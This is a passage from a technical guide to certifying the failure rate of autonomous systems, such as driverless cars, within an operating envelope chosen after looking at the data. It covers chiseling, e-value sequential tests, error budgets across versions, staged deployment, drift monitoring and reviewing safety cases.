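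The results inside the region remain unbiased because they have not influenced its shape. If the cases are independent, a car's frequent failures in fog are not evidence about whether it was lucky on dry days. In the original example, by contrast, the developer kept a dry-day condition because its score was low, so conditions with lucky scores were more likely to be kept. Under chiseling, engineers decide whether to keep a condition before anyone sees its score. Restoring a removed condition would bring the bias back, since engineers would be most tempted to restore those with good results.

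In the running example, the program could have hidden all 2,000 results. The requirement would still be at most 2% failures with an error level of 5%.

| What the engineers remove | Results revealed | Still hidden | Test of what remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog in all four settings, because engineers expect it to be hardest | 26 failures in 400 | 1,600 cases in 16 conditions | None |
| Rainy nights in all four settings, because many fog failures were on wet roads | 21 failures in 400 | 1,200 cases in 12 conditions | At 2%, up to 14 failures allowed; there are 17, so it fails |
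| Car parks on dry nights and rainy days, because the car did badly in car parks in both earlier groups | 8 failures in 200 | 1,000 cases in ten conditions | At 3.06%, up to 11 failures allowed; there are nine, so it passes |

The first test has a 2% chance of a wrong certificate. The second can have a 3.06% chance, because the chance of no wrong certificate from either test is then 0.98 × 0.9694 = 0.95.

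The second test must also take into account that the first one failed. The engineers know that the 12 conditions had at least 15 failures, eight of them in the two conditions just removed, so the other ten must have had at least seven. This hardly changes the pass mark here, because at a 2% failure rate fewer than seven failures in 1,000 cases would be extremely rare anyway. When tests overlap more closely, the adjustment makes chiseling more powerful than a Bonferroni correction.

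The developer ends up with the same envelope as before, but can now certify it with the original data. The test allows 11 failures in 1,000 cases, almost as many as the 12 allowed with new data and far more than the 1 allowed after correcting for every possible set. A system with a 1% failure rate in these ten conditions would have about a 70% chance of passing, compared with 44% if the developer had split the original data in half. This advantage depends on the engineers finding the right conditions to remove without seeing the results for the others.

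#### How chiseling compares with splitting the data

Ordinary data splitting is a special case of chiseling in which the model stays fixed after it is trained on the first part of the data. Chiseling can update the model with each newly revealed result, so it can start with a smaller training set and keep more cases for the test.

Cheng and colleagues compared it with ordinary splitting and with a version that tests ten nested regions. They scored each method by how far its region's average outcome exceeded the requirement, multiplied by the share of the population the region covered.

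| Data | Gain over the next-best method |
|---|---|
| Simulated yes-or-no outcomes, with a required success rate above 90% | 40–150% |
| Simulated trials in which the treatment helped some people and not others | 20–59% |
| Similar trials analysed with an unsuitable model | 13–40% |
| A survey experiment with 36,501 responses | 32–141% |

These figures compare each method at its best setting, which a developer would not know in advance. Chiseling also did better when the researchers combined three settings with a Bonferroni correction, which a user could do in practice. It sometimes beat data splitting even when data splitting had twice as many cases.

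The survey asked Americans about government spending on either "welfare" or "assistance to the poor", with the wording chosen at random. The second wording raised support by about 35 percentage points on average, and the researchers looked for groups in which the difference was especially large. They restricted the groups to simple ranges, such as an age between two limits. When they used all the data and required an average difference above 45 points, chiseling found a group containing about 4% of the respondents, with an observed difference of 50 points. A developer could restrict an envelope to simple ranges in the same way, so that an instrument can check it.

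If the system is already good everywhere, chiseling can do worse than a single test of the whole intended use, because it may use part of the error level on smaller regions. Reserving half of the error level for the whole intended use limits that loss. In Cheng and colleagues' treatment model, where no group is harmed, the expected score is then at most 12.5 percentage points lower than with a single test of everyone, given a large enough sample.

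Chiseling certifies a region at one cut-off but does not directly estimate the failure rate inside it. It also requires more discipline than most testing teams are used to. The developer in the running example had already read all 2,000 scores and so could no longer use this method.

### Correcting the estimate after the search

A developer who has already picked the best-looking envelope may want a less biased estimate of its performance. León and Anderson (2026), in *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery*, get such estimates for medical trials by repeating the selection many times on slightly altered data.

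The method starts with a fixed list of possible patient groups and an estimated treatment effect for each. Each repetition gives every patient a random weight, which shifts all the estimates together, and applies the original selection rule again. The selected group may differ from the original one, and it tends to be a group whose estimate the weights increased. The average increase indicates how much luck probably inflated the original group's estimate. The method subtracts this average from the original estimate and uses the variation between repetitions to calculate a wider confidence interval.

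They tested the correction in simulated trials by searching for patients whom a treatment might harm. The outcome was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly patients in the two arms suffer an event such as a relapse. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a higher one means harm. The true ratio in the suspect group was 1. With one search method, the uncorrected estimate was 63% too high on average, and the corrected one was 6.6% too low. The interval contained the true effect in the selected group 98% of the time.

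The correction does not stop the search from finding harm where none exists. The three search methods in the study wrongly reported a harmful group in 66%, 70% and 98% of the simulated trials. The correction makes the reported effect less extreme, but someone else has to decide whether the group should have been reported. Similarly, it could give a developer a better estimate for a chosen envelope without limiting the chance that the envelope fails its requirement.

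The correction is also uncertain. For one group in a breast cancer trial, the fast version gave a hazard ratio of 1.44, while a slower version that reran the whole analysis gave 1.94. The correction works only if there are enough failures. León and Anderson considered only groups with at least ten events in each arm. A condition with no failures in 100 cases would still have none after any reweighting, even if that score was due to luck.

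### Choosing a method

All the methods in the table assume that the cases are independent and come from the intended use.

| Method | Claim proved | Extra assumptions | Data needed | Freedom to search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni or Holm on separate conditions | Every-condition, for those that pass | None | 297 failure-free cases per condition for Bonferroni in the running example | Any condition on a fixed list |
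| Geifman and El-Yaniv | Average among accepted cases | The thresholds visited count as fixed | About 5,000 labelled images in the CIFAR-10 test | One confidence threshold |
| Learn then Test | Average, for each setting that passes | None | 500 to 1,000 drives in the visibility example | Any passing setting on a fixed list |
| Reeve and colleagues | Every point in the region | A known limit on how fast the failure rate changes | Rises steeply with the number of measurements | Any region from a fixed family of shapes |
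| Müller and colleagues | Every point in the region | Failures never become rarer as conditions get harder | Many acceptable cases at or beyond each certified point | Any region that fits the assumed direction |
| Chiseling | Average over the final region | Nobody sees results inside the region | 1,000 cases with up to 11 failures in the worked example | Any way of shrinking, but no restoring |
| León and Anderson | None; a corrected estimate and interval | A fixed list of candidates and a fixed selection rule | At least ten events per trial arm in their examples | Any candidate on the list |

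Bonferroni is preferable when the list of conditions is short and there are plenty of cases, because it is simple and proves the stronger claim. If there is one obvious scale, such as visibility or confidence, fixed-sequence testing will usually certify more. Chiseling is the best choice when the shape of the envelope is unclear and an average claim is enough, but the developer must choose it before anyone looks at the results.

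### Problems that a correction cannot fix

A correction for multiple tests does not help if the test cases are related to one another or do not represent later use. Methods that account for a change in the mix of cases can be very conservative. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) tested two methods with formal guarantees in 1,024 simulated settings. One certified a threshold in 583 of them, and the other in only eight.

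A developer that did not log its search for an envelope can sometimes partly correct for it afterward. If it cannot remember which combinations of the 20 conditions the team considered, it can correct for all 1,048,575 possible combinations. But this correction does not cover informal choices, such as which results to discard. If the team made any of these after seeing the scores, nobody knows how many alternatives to count, and the developer needs new data.

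More than 5% of the certificates issued can be wrong even when every test has a valid 5% error level. *Certify or Refuse* distinguishes the error rate among all attempts, which these methods control, from the error rate among issued certificates. Suppose developers submit 100 envelopes for the registered test of 1,000 cases. Ninety have failure rates just above 2%, and ten have rates of 1%. About three of the bad envelopes and eight of the good ones will pass, so more than a quarter of the certificates will be wrong.

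## Testing while evidence accumulates and the envelope changes

The registered plan for the running example allows a single analysis, after drive 1,000. Few companies would wait that long to look at their results, and engineers keep adjusting the boundary as they learn. A developer who looks early and adjusts the boundary can still earn a valid certificate, but can't use an ordinary test to do it.

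### Looking until the result is good

Suppose the developer checks the results after 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 drives, and certifies the envelope the first time the failure count meets the ordinary 5% pass mark for that many drives. The marks allow at most 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12 failures, respectively. A system that fails in exactly 2% of drives will get a certificate about 10% of the time, compared with about 4% under the single analysis.

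Failures come in whole numbers, which keeps the real error at each of these looks below 5% and limits the damage. In the textbook case, where a two-sided test of a normally distributed average has exactly 5% error at each look, five equally spaced looks produce a false alarm about 14% of the time, and ten looks about 19%. *Steady Continuous Monitoring is (Just Barely) Impossible for Tests of Unbounded Length* (2024) gives the worst case as the number of looks times the error level, or 25% for five looks. The real figure is lower because each look reuses the earlier data, so the false alarms overlap.

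If testing has no end date, someone who stops the first time the p-value drops below a fixed threshold can have a false-alarm rate of 100%, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015). A system exactly at the limit for its operating envelope will therefore pass eventually if the developer keeps driving and checking. A system well above the limit may never pass, and if it does, it will probably be early, while there are few results.

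### Planning the looks in advance

Medical researchers have dealt with this since the 1970s by planning when they will look at the data and dividing the error level among those looks. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes the error level as a budget and uses a spending function to set how much of it is available as data arrive. The function starts at zero, never decreases and reaches the full 5% at the last look. Pocock's version is about equally strict at every look. O'Brien and Fleming's is very strict early on and close to an ordinary test at the end. This suits safety work, since few people would want to certify a car after only a hundred drives.

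In the running example, the developer could register one extra look after 500 drives. The system would be certified at that point if it had three failures or fewer. Otherwise, the test would continue to 1,000 drives with the pass mark still at 12. The first look accounts for about one percentage point of the plan's 4.3% error. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass at the first look about 76% of the time. The developer can add this look without lowering the final pass mark only because the pass mark of 12 had left part of the allowed 5% error unused.

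The developer still has to set the maximum size of the test in advance. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that spending functions allow a flexible schedule of looks at the data, but the allowed type I error is used up after the last look. A developer with 13 failures in 1,000 drives therefore cannot add another 200 drives and test again.

### Certifying with an e-value

An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis, and its average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. It works like a bettor's money. The developer starts with one unit and bets, case after case, against the hypothesis that the failure rate is 2% or more. If that hypothesis is true, the bets are fair or unfavorable, so the developer's money is unlikely ever to grow large. A large sum is therefore evidence that the failure rate is below 2%.

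*Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) notes that the simplest e-value is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of each outcome if the alternative is true divided by its probability under the hypothesis. Suppose the developer expects a failure rate of 0.5%. Each success multiplies the e-value by 0.995 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.015, and each failure multiplies it by 0.005 ÷ 0.02, or 0.25. The developer certifies the envelope when the e-value reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% error level.

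This takes 198 successes if there are no failures. Each failure divides the total by four, so the developer needs about 91 more successes to make up for it.

| Failures | Cases needed if the developer fixes the size in advance | Cases needed with the e-value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 198 |
| 1 | 236 | 290 |
| 2 | 313 | 382 |
| 3 | 386 | 475 |
| 4 | 456 | 567 |

Testing with the e-value takes between a fifth and a third more cases, but the developer does not have to choose a row of the table beforehand. For the developer who planned 149 cases and saw one failure, extending the ordinary test to 236 cases raised the error to about 7.5%. With the e-value, the total after those 149 cases is 2.4, and 141 more successes will bring it to 20. *Safe Testing* (2019) calls adding cases in this way optional continuation.

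The proof that the error stays at or below 5% takes two lines:

1. If the failure rate *p* is 2% or more, the average multiplier is (1 − *p*) × 0.995/0.98 + *p* × 0.25 ≤ 1, so the total averages at most 1 whenever the developer stops.
2. If the developer stops on reaching 20, that average is at least 20 times the probability of ever reaching 20, so the probability is at most 1/20.

The first line relies on the optional stopping theorem. The version in *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) holds for any stopping rule because the total can never fall below zero. The second line is Ville's inequality. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates it with a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. The proof, like an ordinary test, assumes independent cases drawn at random from the envelope.

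#### Choosing the bet

The multipliers above suit a system that fails about 0.5% of the time. Such a system would need about 370 cases on average to get its certificate, and one that fails 1% of the time would need about 2,550. If the failure rate is above roughly 1.1%, the total tends to shrink, so a system comfortably within the 2% limit may never get its certificate.

If the developer bets on 1% instead, the multipliers are 1.010 and 0.5. A run with no failures then takes 296 cases, each failure adds about 68, and a system that fails 1% of the time needs about 960 cases on average. A developer who is unsure can put half of the starting unit on each bet and add the two totals. The bet can also change from case to case, as long as it depends only on earlier results. The developer should register whichever rule it chooses.

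The threshold of 20 is somewhat cautious. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a tester who commits to a maximum number of cases can use a lower threshold, but if the tester continues past that maximum, the error rate may exceed its intended limit.

The same kind of test can be run against every possible failure rate. The rates that the data have not yet ruled out form the current range, and updating this range as data arrive gives a confidence sequence, a confidence bound that holds at all times at once. If a company published a 95% bound of this kind every morning, the chance that it was ever wrong would be at most 5% as long as conditions stayed the same. An ordinary 95% bound limits the chance of error to 5% only for a single day chosen in advance.

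### Changing the boundary in mid-course

E-values let the developer check the results at any time, but not redraw the envelope in response and still count the earlier drives. Suppose 300 drives, 30 in each of the ten conditions, produce three failures, two of them on rural roads on rainy days. The e-value is 1.4. If the developer drops that condition and recalculates from the other 270 drives, which had one failure, the e-value rises to 14.9. Another 20 successes would then bring a certificate, even though the system has not improved.

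All 300 drives have now been used to select the narrowed envelope, so its running total restarts at 1 and counts only cases collected after the change. Chiseling would avoid the restart, but someone who has been watching the total as it accumulates cannot use that method. The restart affects only the certificate and does not change how soon the cars should leave a dangerous road.

When a developer widens the envelope, the original part keeps its certificate if the software and conditions are unchanged, but the developer needs evidence from the added part. Pooling old and new cases is risky because a large safe area can hide a small dangerous one. If the original envelope fails 1% of the time and the addition makes up 10% of use, the addition could fail 11% of the time and the overall rate would still be only 2%. To certify the addition, the developer needs 198 failure-free cases there, however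 long the record is elsewhere.

Discarding all the old evidence can seem wasteful when the new conditions are probably easier. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a compromise for a car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor states how confident they are that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and the method calculates the lowest confidence in summer safety consistent with this belief and the driving record.

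In their example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The target is at most one failure in 1,000 scenarios. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the thousand winter ones raises confidence that the target is met from 84% to 90%, and further winter driving hardly helps.

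The saving is modest even in a favourable case. Developers usually widen an envelope towards harder conditions, such as from dry days to fog, and nobody could honestly claim that fog is no worse than dry weather. The method also assumes no failures in either season, and its result depends on beliefs that the assessor must justify separately.

### One error allowance for all versions

Restarting the evidence keeps each test valid, but a developer who restarts often enough can still get a false pass. Suppose a company tests an envelope, gives up when a pass looks out of reach, removes the worst condition and resets the evidence total to 1. If every version has a true failure rate of 2%, each attempt has up to a 5% chance of producing a wrong certificate. The chance of at least one wrong certificate can reach 23% after five versions and exceed 50% after 14.

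The remedy is again to divide one error level, such as 5%, among all the versions, but here the developer doesn't need to know in advance how many there will be. The first version might get half of the 5%, the second half of what remains, and so on. The shares never add up to more than 5%, so the chance of ever certifying a bad version is at most 5%, however many versions there are. *graphMTP* (2026) uses the same kind of sum for a family of hypotheses whose shares the researcher fixes in advance.

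| Version | Share of the error level | Certify when the total reaches | Failure-free cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 243 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 80 | 289 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 160 | 335 |
| 4 | 0.3125% | 320 | 380 |

Each further version lengthens the required clean run by about 46 cases, and the tenth would need 654. A robotaxi company could collect that many quickly, but a hospital studying a rare disease might not collect them even over several years. An abandoned test also uses up its share, since otherwise a developer could quit every unpromising test without penalty.

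### Building confidence by deploying in stages

Some safety targets are so strict that no test before deployment could show that a system meets them. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles without a fatality, according to a calculation cited by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. They propose estimating something more modest, the probability that a system will complete a certain amount of further operation without an accident, given what we knew beforehand and its accident-free operation so far.

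Their argument starts with a prior probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design faults at all. If it does have faults, nobody knows how often they cause accidents, so the method assumes the least favourable rate. A system with very frequent accidents would probably have had one already, and one with very rare accidents would probably survive the next period too. The worst case lies in between. If *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the operation so far, and the future period is *k* times as long, the confidence in a future without accidents is at least the smallest value of

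(*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*<sup>1+*k*</sup>) ÷ (*P* + (1 − *P*)*x*).

With *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, the minimum confidence is about 94%, at an *x* of about 0.7. With *P* = 0.92, it rises to 95%. Two accident-free months would then justify 95% confidence that the next ten will also be accident-free, if the fleet stays the same size.

A growing fleet uses up this margin faster. If the company adds vehicles at a constant rate from the start, the same evidence covers about 1.45 times the elapsed time instead of five times. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which cuts the period covered to about ten months. If the company adds only three a month during the third year, the period never drops below 15.4 months. A regulator could use such a calculation to decide how fast a fleet may expand.

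The assumptions are demanding:

- The system and its use stay the same. A year of summer driving does not support a winter service, and a software update breaks the link unless there is good evidence that it made nothing worse.
- Past trips are representative of future ones, and accidents on different trips are independent.
- There have been no accidents. A single one destroys the confidence that this method provides, even though an acceptably safe system will have one eventually.
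- Someone can justify the prior probability. Bishop and colleagues think a high chance of no dangerous faults is plausible for a simple safety monitor on a mining truck, but not for a car on public roads, where they would assume a very low accident rate instead and apply the method only to a short early period.

The result also depends heavily on the prior. For 95% confidence in a future period as long as the past one, *P* must be at least 0.82, and for a period 100 times as long it must already be almost 0.95. For a post hoc envelope, past operation should be counted only from when the developer set the boundary, because the earlier data were used to choose it.

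The records also have to be detailed enough. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can either miss a hazard or intervene unnecessarily. A log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use it cautiously. They recommend tagging each decision with the software version and operating conditions, which a developer would need anyway to know which envelope a trip belongs to.

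#### Early exposure is itself a risk

Staged deployment collects its evidence from people who use the system, or share the road with it, before anyone knows whether it is safe. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show how large that early risk may be. Suppose a safety case claims at most one accident in a billion trips, and its assessors are 99% sure that it is right. If it is wrong, they trust only that there will be no more than one accident in 1,000 trips. The upper bound on the risk of the next trip is then

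0.99 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.01 × 10<sup>−3</sup> ≈ 10<sup>−5</sup>,

or 10,000 times the claimed figure. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so tightening the claim to one in a trillion would make no practical difference.

Safe operation lowers this bound only slowly. If the assessors are 80% sure of a claimed rate of one accident in 100,000 trips, they need about 1,000 accident-free trips before they can believe even a rate of one in 10,000. The risk is most uncertain during those trips, and the people exposed to it may have had no say.

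This is a good reason to keep the first stage small and use safety drivers, but it does not rule out staged deployment. A full launch would expose more people to the same doubt. The calculation also shows where more work before launch would help most. Strigini (2025) suggests adding a backup claim, which is weaker than the main claim but should hold even if the main one fails. In his example, an assessor has 90% confidence that mishaps occur at most once in ten million missions, but can assume only a limit of one in 100 if that claim is wrong. The upper bound on the risk is therefore about one in 1,000 per mission. If the assessor could be certain of a backup claim of one in 10,000, the bound would fall to about one in 100,000. For a car, the backup claim might rest on a separate emergency braking system or a low speed limit.

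### Gradual decline through approved updates

A system can also get worse through a series of updates that each seem acceptable. Drug researchers call a similar problem bio-creep. It happens when a trial shows that a new drug is "not much worse" than the current one, the new drug becomes the standard, and the next trial allows another small loss.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this for diagnostic software. They measured sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update was acceptable if it lost no more than five percentage points on either measure and improved at least one. The simulated developer kept proposing updates that lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure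 lost. Each update was acceptable on its own, but together they made the software worse on both measures. The table shows averages after 200 rounds.

| What an update is compared with | Models approved, including the first | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| The latest approved model | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| The original model | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
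| Every earlier approved model, with a limit on bad approvals | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing each update with the original model stopped the decline here, but it failed in a second simulation, where updates first improved the software and then alternately worsened and improved it. Once the software was much better than the original, an update could lose most of that gain and still pass. This rule ended with a sensitivity of 75%, compared with 80% for the rule that used every earlier model.

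The stricter rule did not block useful updates when the developer simply retrained the software on more data. Sensitivity rose from 57% to 95%, almost the same as with no controls. But the rule limits bad approvals only within a moving window of 15 rounds, and the developer regains its error allowance as old tests leave the window. With an unlimited window, the allowance would run down until hardly anything could pass. Feng and colleagues suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

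An operating envelope can creep in the same way. A developer might lower the minimum visibility from 1,000 metres to 950, then to 900, and show each time that the failure rate has risen by no more than half a percentage point. Six such steps could raise the failure rate from 1% to 4%. Testing every version against the fixed 2% limit prevents that, but still allows the rate to rise from 0.5% to just under 2%. A developer who has advertised the 0.5% rate should also compare each new envelope with the best earlier one.

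This kind of error control assumes stable conditions. When Feng and colleagues simulated conditions that kept changing which model was better, their controlled rule ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% for leaving the original model unchanged. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses this problem with a method that can also abstain, so the software gives no answer when no version looks reliable. Abstaining in effect shrinks the envelope when conditions become unpredictable. If conditions change gradually, the method keeps the average loss below the penalty for abstaining plus a fixed margin.

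### Watching for changed conditions

A certificate describes the conditions in which the developer collected the evidence. Roads, patients and users change, so the developer needs a second test that runs throughout deployment. This test assumes that the failure rate is still within the limit and raises an alarm when the evidence against that assumption becomes strong.

In *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025) build such an alarm from the same betting game. After each case, the alarm multiplies its total by 1 + λ(*z* − ε), where *z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, ε is the limit and λ sets the size of the bet. Failures now make the total grow. If the true failure rate never exceeds the limit, the chance of the total ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, whatever else changes. Replacing *z* − ε with ε − *z*, with a limit of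 0.02 and a λ of 0.75/0.98, gives exactly the certification test in the running example. The certification test supports a claim about the future only if conditions stay the same.

The size of the bet strongly affects how quickly the alarm sounds after a long safe record. Suppose a developer bets that the failure rate has doubled to 4%, so each failure doubles the total and each success multiplies it by 0.98. If the rate is 4% from the first day, the alarm sounds after roughly 400 trips. But if the fleet first completes 1,000 trips at a failure rate of 0.5%, the total falls to about one 25-millionth, and the alarm then takes about 2,500 trips at 4% to sound. Timans and colleagues avoid much of this delay by setting the bet from recent results and betting nothing while the recent failure rate is below the limit.

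They tested the alarm on image classification with a growing share of unfamiliar images, on satellite photographs taken over several years, and on data from a ship's decaying turbine. Tracking the average failure rate gave quicker warnings but too many false ones. The betting methods kept false alarms within the limit but warned later, and the version described above had the shortest delays among them. The guarantee covers each confidence threshold separately, so an operator who watches many thresholds and keeps switching to one that has not yet raised an alarm needs a further correction.

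Monitoring also requires someone to check whether each answer was right, which may take a specialist's time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by having a second model label most cases. People label a small sample, and the method uses it to estimate and subtract the second model's average error. A poor second model therefore delays the alarm but does not cause more false alarms.

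In their image test, with one human label and 15 machine labels per step, the average risk crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 800 using human labels alone, and a method without human labels raised no alarm during the test. In a test with a language model that began to receive harder questions at step 200, the risk crossed the limit at step 280 and the alarm came at about step 500. These delays are long enough that the system in the image test handled more than 2,500 cases between the crossing and the alarm. The alarms come late partly because the method tracks the average risk since deployment, and low risk early on keeps that average down.

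If the failure rate rises from 1% to 10% in a condition that makes up 10% of trips, the overall rate rises from 1% to only 1.9%, which is still below the 2% level the alarm is set to detect. The developer can run a separate alarm for each of the ten conditions. Raising each alarm's threshold from 20 to 200 keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, but each alarm then takes longer to sound.

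A false alarm usually does less harm than a false certificate, so the two tests do not need the same error level. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in their main experiments. In the example with a doubled failure rate, accepting a 20% chance would lower the threshold from 20 to 5 and cut the average wait from roughly 400 trips to under 250. After an alarm, the developer can pause service in the affected conditions, as Waymo did on freeways, and investigate before deciding whether to move the boundary.

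## Putting the evidence into a safety case and reviewing it

A statistical certificate covers only the failure rate inside the envelope. The safety case must also show that the developer drew the boundary fairly and that the system will stay within it, so safety engineers split the top claim into smaller ones. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual parts of a safety case in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an established fact such as a test result, and an argument is the reasoning that connects them.

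### Five claims that need separate evidence

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Fixed boundary: the developer settled the envelope before collecting the confirmation data | A dated registration, time-stamped test drives and a log of who saw which results |
| Failure rate: the rate inside the envelope is below the limit | The registered test |
| Staying inside: real use remains within the envelope | Trip records compared with independent records of weather and roads |
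| Exit detection: the system or its operator notices in time when conditions leave the envelope | Trials in which conditions cross the boundary, with the delay before the alarm |
| After an exit: what happens next is tolerable | Trials of stops and handovers in the places where exits occur |

The safety case has to define "in time" as a number. A car travelling at 25 metres a second covers 250 metres in ten seconds, so an alarm that comes ten seconds late may be useless.

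Even a perfect test of the failure rate does not establish the other claims. Suppose the car in the running example fails on 1% of drives inside its envelope, which excludes fog. All 1,000 test drives stayed inside the envelope because dispatchers did not send cars out when fog was forecast. In service, the company accepts trips every day, and fog arrives during 10% of them. On 60% of those foggy trips, the car detects the fog in time and pulls over, but pulling over fails 5% of the time. On the other 40%, it drives on, and 30% of those trips end in failure.

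The failure rate on foggy trips is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30%, or 15%. Over all trips it is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15%, or 2.4%. The test measured the envelope correctly, but customers face a failure rate above the 2% limit. If the car never failed inside the envelope, 1.5% of all trips would still fail. Noticing the fog on 90% of foggy trips would bring the total down to 1.65%.

Drives that never leave the envelope provide no evidence about exit detection. To show with 95% confidence that the car detects at least 95% of exits, the developer needs 59 independent exits without a miss.

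The car's own log is a poor source for counting exits from the operating envelope. Lin and colleagues point out that operational data depend on which events somebody chose to log and how they defined them. A car that fails to detect fog will not log an exit, so a worse detector can lead to fewer logged exits. Weather stations or roadside cameras can reveal the exits that the car missed.

### Recording the history of the envelope

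The safety case should list every boundary the developer tried, the results that led to each change, and how the developer used each set of data. In the running example, the record might look like this:

| Version | Boundary | Reason for it | Data collected | Use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 20 conditions | The test plan, written before any results | 2,000 cases | To choose version 2 |
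| 2 | Ten conditions | The other ten had more than two failures in 100 cases | 1,000 drives with 15 failures; at most 11 allowed | To test version 2, which failed, and then to choose version 3 |
| 3 | Nine conditions, without rural roads on rainy days | Eight of the 15 failures happened there | 1,000 new drives with seven failures; at most ten allowed | To test version 3, which passed |

This developer expected to need more than one attempt, so it gave version 2 half of the 5% error level and version 3 a quarter, which is why the pass marks are 11 and 10 instead of 12. For each change, the record should also give the date, the software version, any technical reason and the names of those who had seen the results.

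Software can help keep such a record. Lee and colleagues propose a "builder" that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing, a "validator" that government bodies or accredited outsiders use to check it, and a "registry" that stores verified cases so auditors can trace changes. A registry that held only verified cases would be misleading for a post hoc envelope, because the failed version 2 would be missing.

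### Defeaters

A defeater is a recorded reason why a claim might be false, or why the evidence might not support it. Writing defeaters down gives reviewers something definite to check and makes it harder for a developer to collect only favourable evidence. These are the main ones for a post hoc envelope:

| Defeater | Claim in doubt | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody saw confirmation results before the boundary was final | Fixed boundary | Access logs and a boundary deposited before the first drive |
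| The developer tested other envelopes and did not report them | Failure rate | Complete test logs held by an outsider |
| Engineers reclassified failed drives as outside the envelope | Failure rate | Instrument readings sorted by someone who does not know the outcomes |
| Test drives were easier than ordinary trips | Failure rate | A comparison of test drives with trips in service |
| Customers use the system outside a boundary they find inconvenient | Staying inside | Trip records and technical locks |
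| The condition that makes the system fail also disables the detector | Exit detection | Trials with a second detector that works differently |
| Stopping is itself dangerous | After an exit | Trials in real traffic, with safety drivers |

Conditions that impair both the system and the detector monitoring its operating envelope deserve particular attention. Fog that hides a pedestrian from a car's cameras may also distort a visibility estimate based on those cameras. The car would then tend to miss the exits from its envelope in which it drives worst, and an average detection rate would understate the danger.

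The developer should mark each defeater as answered, accepted or still open. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that in established safety practice, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Under British regulation, risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable", so the owner can stop when further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

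A small chance of a bad stop in heavy traffic might be acceptable on those terms. But nobody can accept the first defeater in the table this way, because without new data the developer has no valid estimate of the risk.

### A reviewer's checks

Suppose a second developer has the same results for version 2 but skips the new drives. It removes rural roads on rainy days from the envelope and reports the seven failures in the remaining 900 or so drives. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate, calculated in the ordinary way, is about 1.5%. The first developer's bound, from seven failures in 1,000 new drives, is about 1.3%. Someone who saw only these figures would have little reason to trust one more than the other.

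A reviewer can separate them by working through these checks in order:

| Check | Sign of trouble | Sound case | Unsound case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask two people to sort sample drives by the written boundary | They disagree | They agree | They agree |
| 2. Compare the date of the boundary with the date of the first confirmation drive | The boundary is later | The boundary is a week older | The boundary is later than every drive |
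| 3. Count the envelopes tested and add up their error levels | Unreported tests, or a total above 5% | Two tests, with a total of 3.75% | One test reported, two boundaries tried |
| 4. Account for every drive | Drives removed after scoring | 1,000 driven and 1,000 scored | About 100 drives missing, with eight failures among them |
| 5. Recalculate the bound | Wrong arithmetic, or related drives counted as independent | Correct | Correct arithmetic, but the formula assumes a boundary fixed in advance |
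| 6. Compare trips in service with outside records | Exits missing from the car's log | Weather stations match the log | Only the car's log is available |
| 7. Read the exit trials | No trials, or only mild exits | 59 fog arrivals, none missed, all followed by a safe stop | No trials; the developer cites the 900 drives |
| 8. Read the defeaters | Every one marked as answered, with no change to the system | Two accepted risks, each with a named owner | No defeaters listed |

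The history of the boundary comes near the start because later calculations cannot fix a boundary drawn from the confirmation data. A reviewer who began with the arithmetic might approve a case with this flaw, because its boundary is clear and its calculations are correct.

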